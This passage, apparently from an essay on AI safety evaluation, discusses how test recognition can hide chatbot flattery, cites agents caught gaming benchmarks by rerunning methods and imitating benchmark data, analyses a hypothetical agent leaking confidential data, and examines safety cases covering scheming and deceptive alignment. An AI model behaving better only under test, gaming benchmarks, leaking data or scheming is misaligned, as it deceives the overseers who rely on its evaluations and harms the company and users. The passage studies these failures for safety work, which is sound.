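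A lower failure rate in tests also does not show that the model will fail less often in use. The rate of flattery in tests, for example, could fall for several other reasons.

| Possible reason for the lower rate | How to check |
|---|---|
| The developers picked a lucky result | Test the chosen model again on new questions |
| The model learned the format of the tests | Use tests with different wording and sources |
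| The model contradicts or refuses everyone | Include users who are right and harmless requests |
| The model recognises tests and behaves better only there | Measure recognition, and test in realistic conversations |

Luck can inflate the score when developers choose the best of many attempts. The agents' best score for each failure came from roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and the measurements had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest score would still be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran a method in the hope of a lucky higher score, and in ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark. The researchers excluded all the attempts they caught.

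Recognition of tests can produce a much larger error. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 5% of the conversations that it recognises as tests and 30% of the others. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

Now suppose that training makes it recognise 80% of them, with no other change:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The measured rate of flattery has fallen by more than half, but real users would still get flattery in 30% of conversations, assuming the chatbot doesn't misclassify those conversations as tests.

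In experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model recognise tests more often. This safeguard limits how much a method can lower the measured rate by improving behaviour only in recognised tests. If recognition in the example stayed at 20%, even perfect behaviour in those tests would lower the rate only from 25% to 24%. A fall to 10% would have to come mostly from better behaviour in conversations that the chatbot did not recognise as tests.

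The safeguard works only if developers can detect when a model recognizes a test. If they check only its written reasoning, they will miss any recognition it doesn't write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Interpretability methods could help developers find signs of recognition inside the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude model was among the studies that had influenced his approach.

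In one of these later experiments, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in simulated conversations covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that these tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Knowing the cause of a failure would help developers judge which further training might undo the gains.

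### Causes in the company around the model

Some causes of hazards lie outside the model, in the company that trains and runs it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) looks for these causes with STPA, a method for examining how commands and feedback in a system can become unsafe. Its example is a hypothetical AI company that lets an AI agent do research using confidential code.

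The control structure has 14 entities, including the agent, its user, the teams responsible for safeguards, the company's file store and the internet. Mylius lists six losses for the company, from stolen intellectual property to a breakdown of its operations, and 18 hazards that could lead to them. He examines in detail one loss and one hazard, the agent's transmission of sensitive data to outsiders. He selects four of the many unsafe control actions he found and explores their loss scenarios, the causal factors that could bring them about.

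In one of the four cases, the responsible team is too slow to shut the system down after an attempt to leak data. Nobody might see the alert at night, or the person on duty might lack the authority to stop the work. These two reasons are invented, but each leads to a specific requirement: alerts must reach someone who is awake, and that person must be allowed to order a shutdown. At an earlier stage, STPA derives a requirement by negating the hazard, but this says only that the agent must not transmit sensitive data to outsiders, not what to build to prevent it.

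Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards but doesn't explain the links. A reviewer would still need a reason for each one. For example, a faster shutdown might stop a slow data leak but do nothing about data that had already leaked.

STPA treats the model as a single controller and doesn't explain what happens inside it, but it can still reveal organisational causes of the model's behaviour. For example, a company might use customer ratings to decide whether a new chatbot is better. If customers rate it highly because it flatters them, the ratings would mislead the company, much as the indicator light probably misled the train operator at Warren Street.

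Mylius concludes that STPA can find causal factors that less structured methods may miss. According to his paper, AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That study concerned reliability, not AI safety. Mylius doesn't compare STPA with another method applied to the same company, and he assumes that an earlier analysis has already found the hazards he starts from.

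### Do frontier safety cases reach causes?

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents, where a root-cause argument would fit most naturally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

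Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most proposed safety cases for frontier models focus on the decision to deploy. In effect, these arguments treat a model as safe because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it. A safety case for an AI model should likewise begin with hazards and cover the model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

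This is a strong objection, and it matters for tracing causes. The flattery in the example came from the RLHF, which an argument limited to tests before deployment might never mention. Feakins and colleagues also point out that some proposals cover only catastrophes, which one proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Flattery would probably not qualify, even though it could cause psychological harm.

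Their short worked example does include a cause. The hazard is that a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the cause is that its training data include relevant information, which developers can't remove completely. The proposed countermeasures are RLHF and, because RLHF is imperfect, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk may then accept what remains, including the extra flattery that RLHF can cause.

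Unusually, the last step openly includes a new hazard created by a countermeasure. But the two countermeasures don't act on the stated cause, because the information stays in the model and the training only makes the model less likely to reveal it. To demonstrate mitigation, the safety argument would have to identify this later link in the causal chain and give evidence that the training works there. It would also have to address whether the two countermeasures fail together, since both depend on how the same network responds to a request.

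The full argument, a GSN diagram, traces hazards to their causes less often. Its top claim is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events: the weapons capability, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The diagram groups the controls for each event by stage (development, deployment and post-deployment) and cites published research to support them. A reviewer can see when each control acts but not which cause it acts on. If engineers sorted a train's safeguards this way, the door sensors and the interlock would both appear under development, and the diagram would not show whether they used the same switch.

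The treatment of remaining risk has a similar gap. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But the lower figure comes from tests, so it describes the remaining risk in use only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

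The diagram could include causes if it had another layer, with claims about the causes of each hazardous event and controls for each cause. For flattery, this layer would contain the claim that RLHF rewards agreement with mistaken users, with the corrected comparisons and the results from the two trained copies below it. For deceptive alignment, the layer would contain mostly hypotheses, because researchers can't yet say with confidence what would cause it in a particular model.
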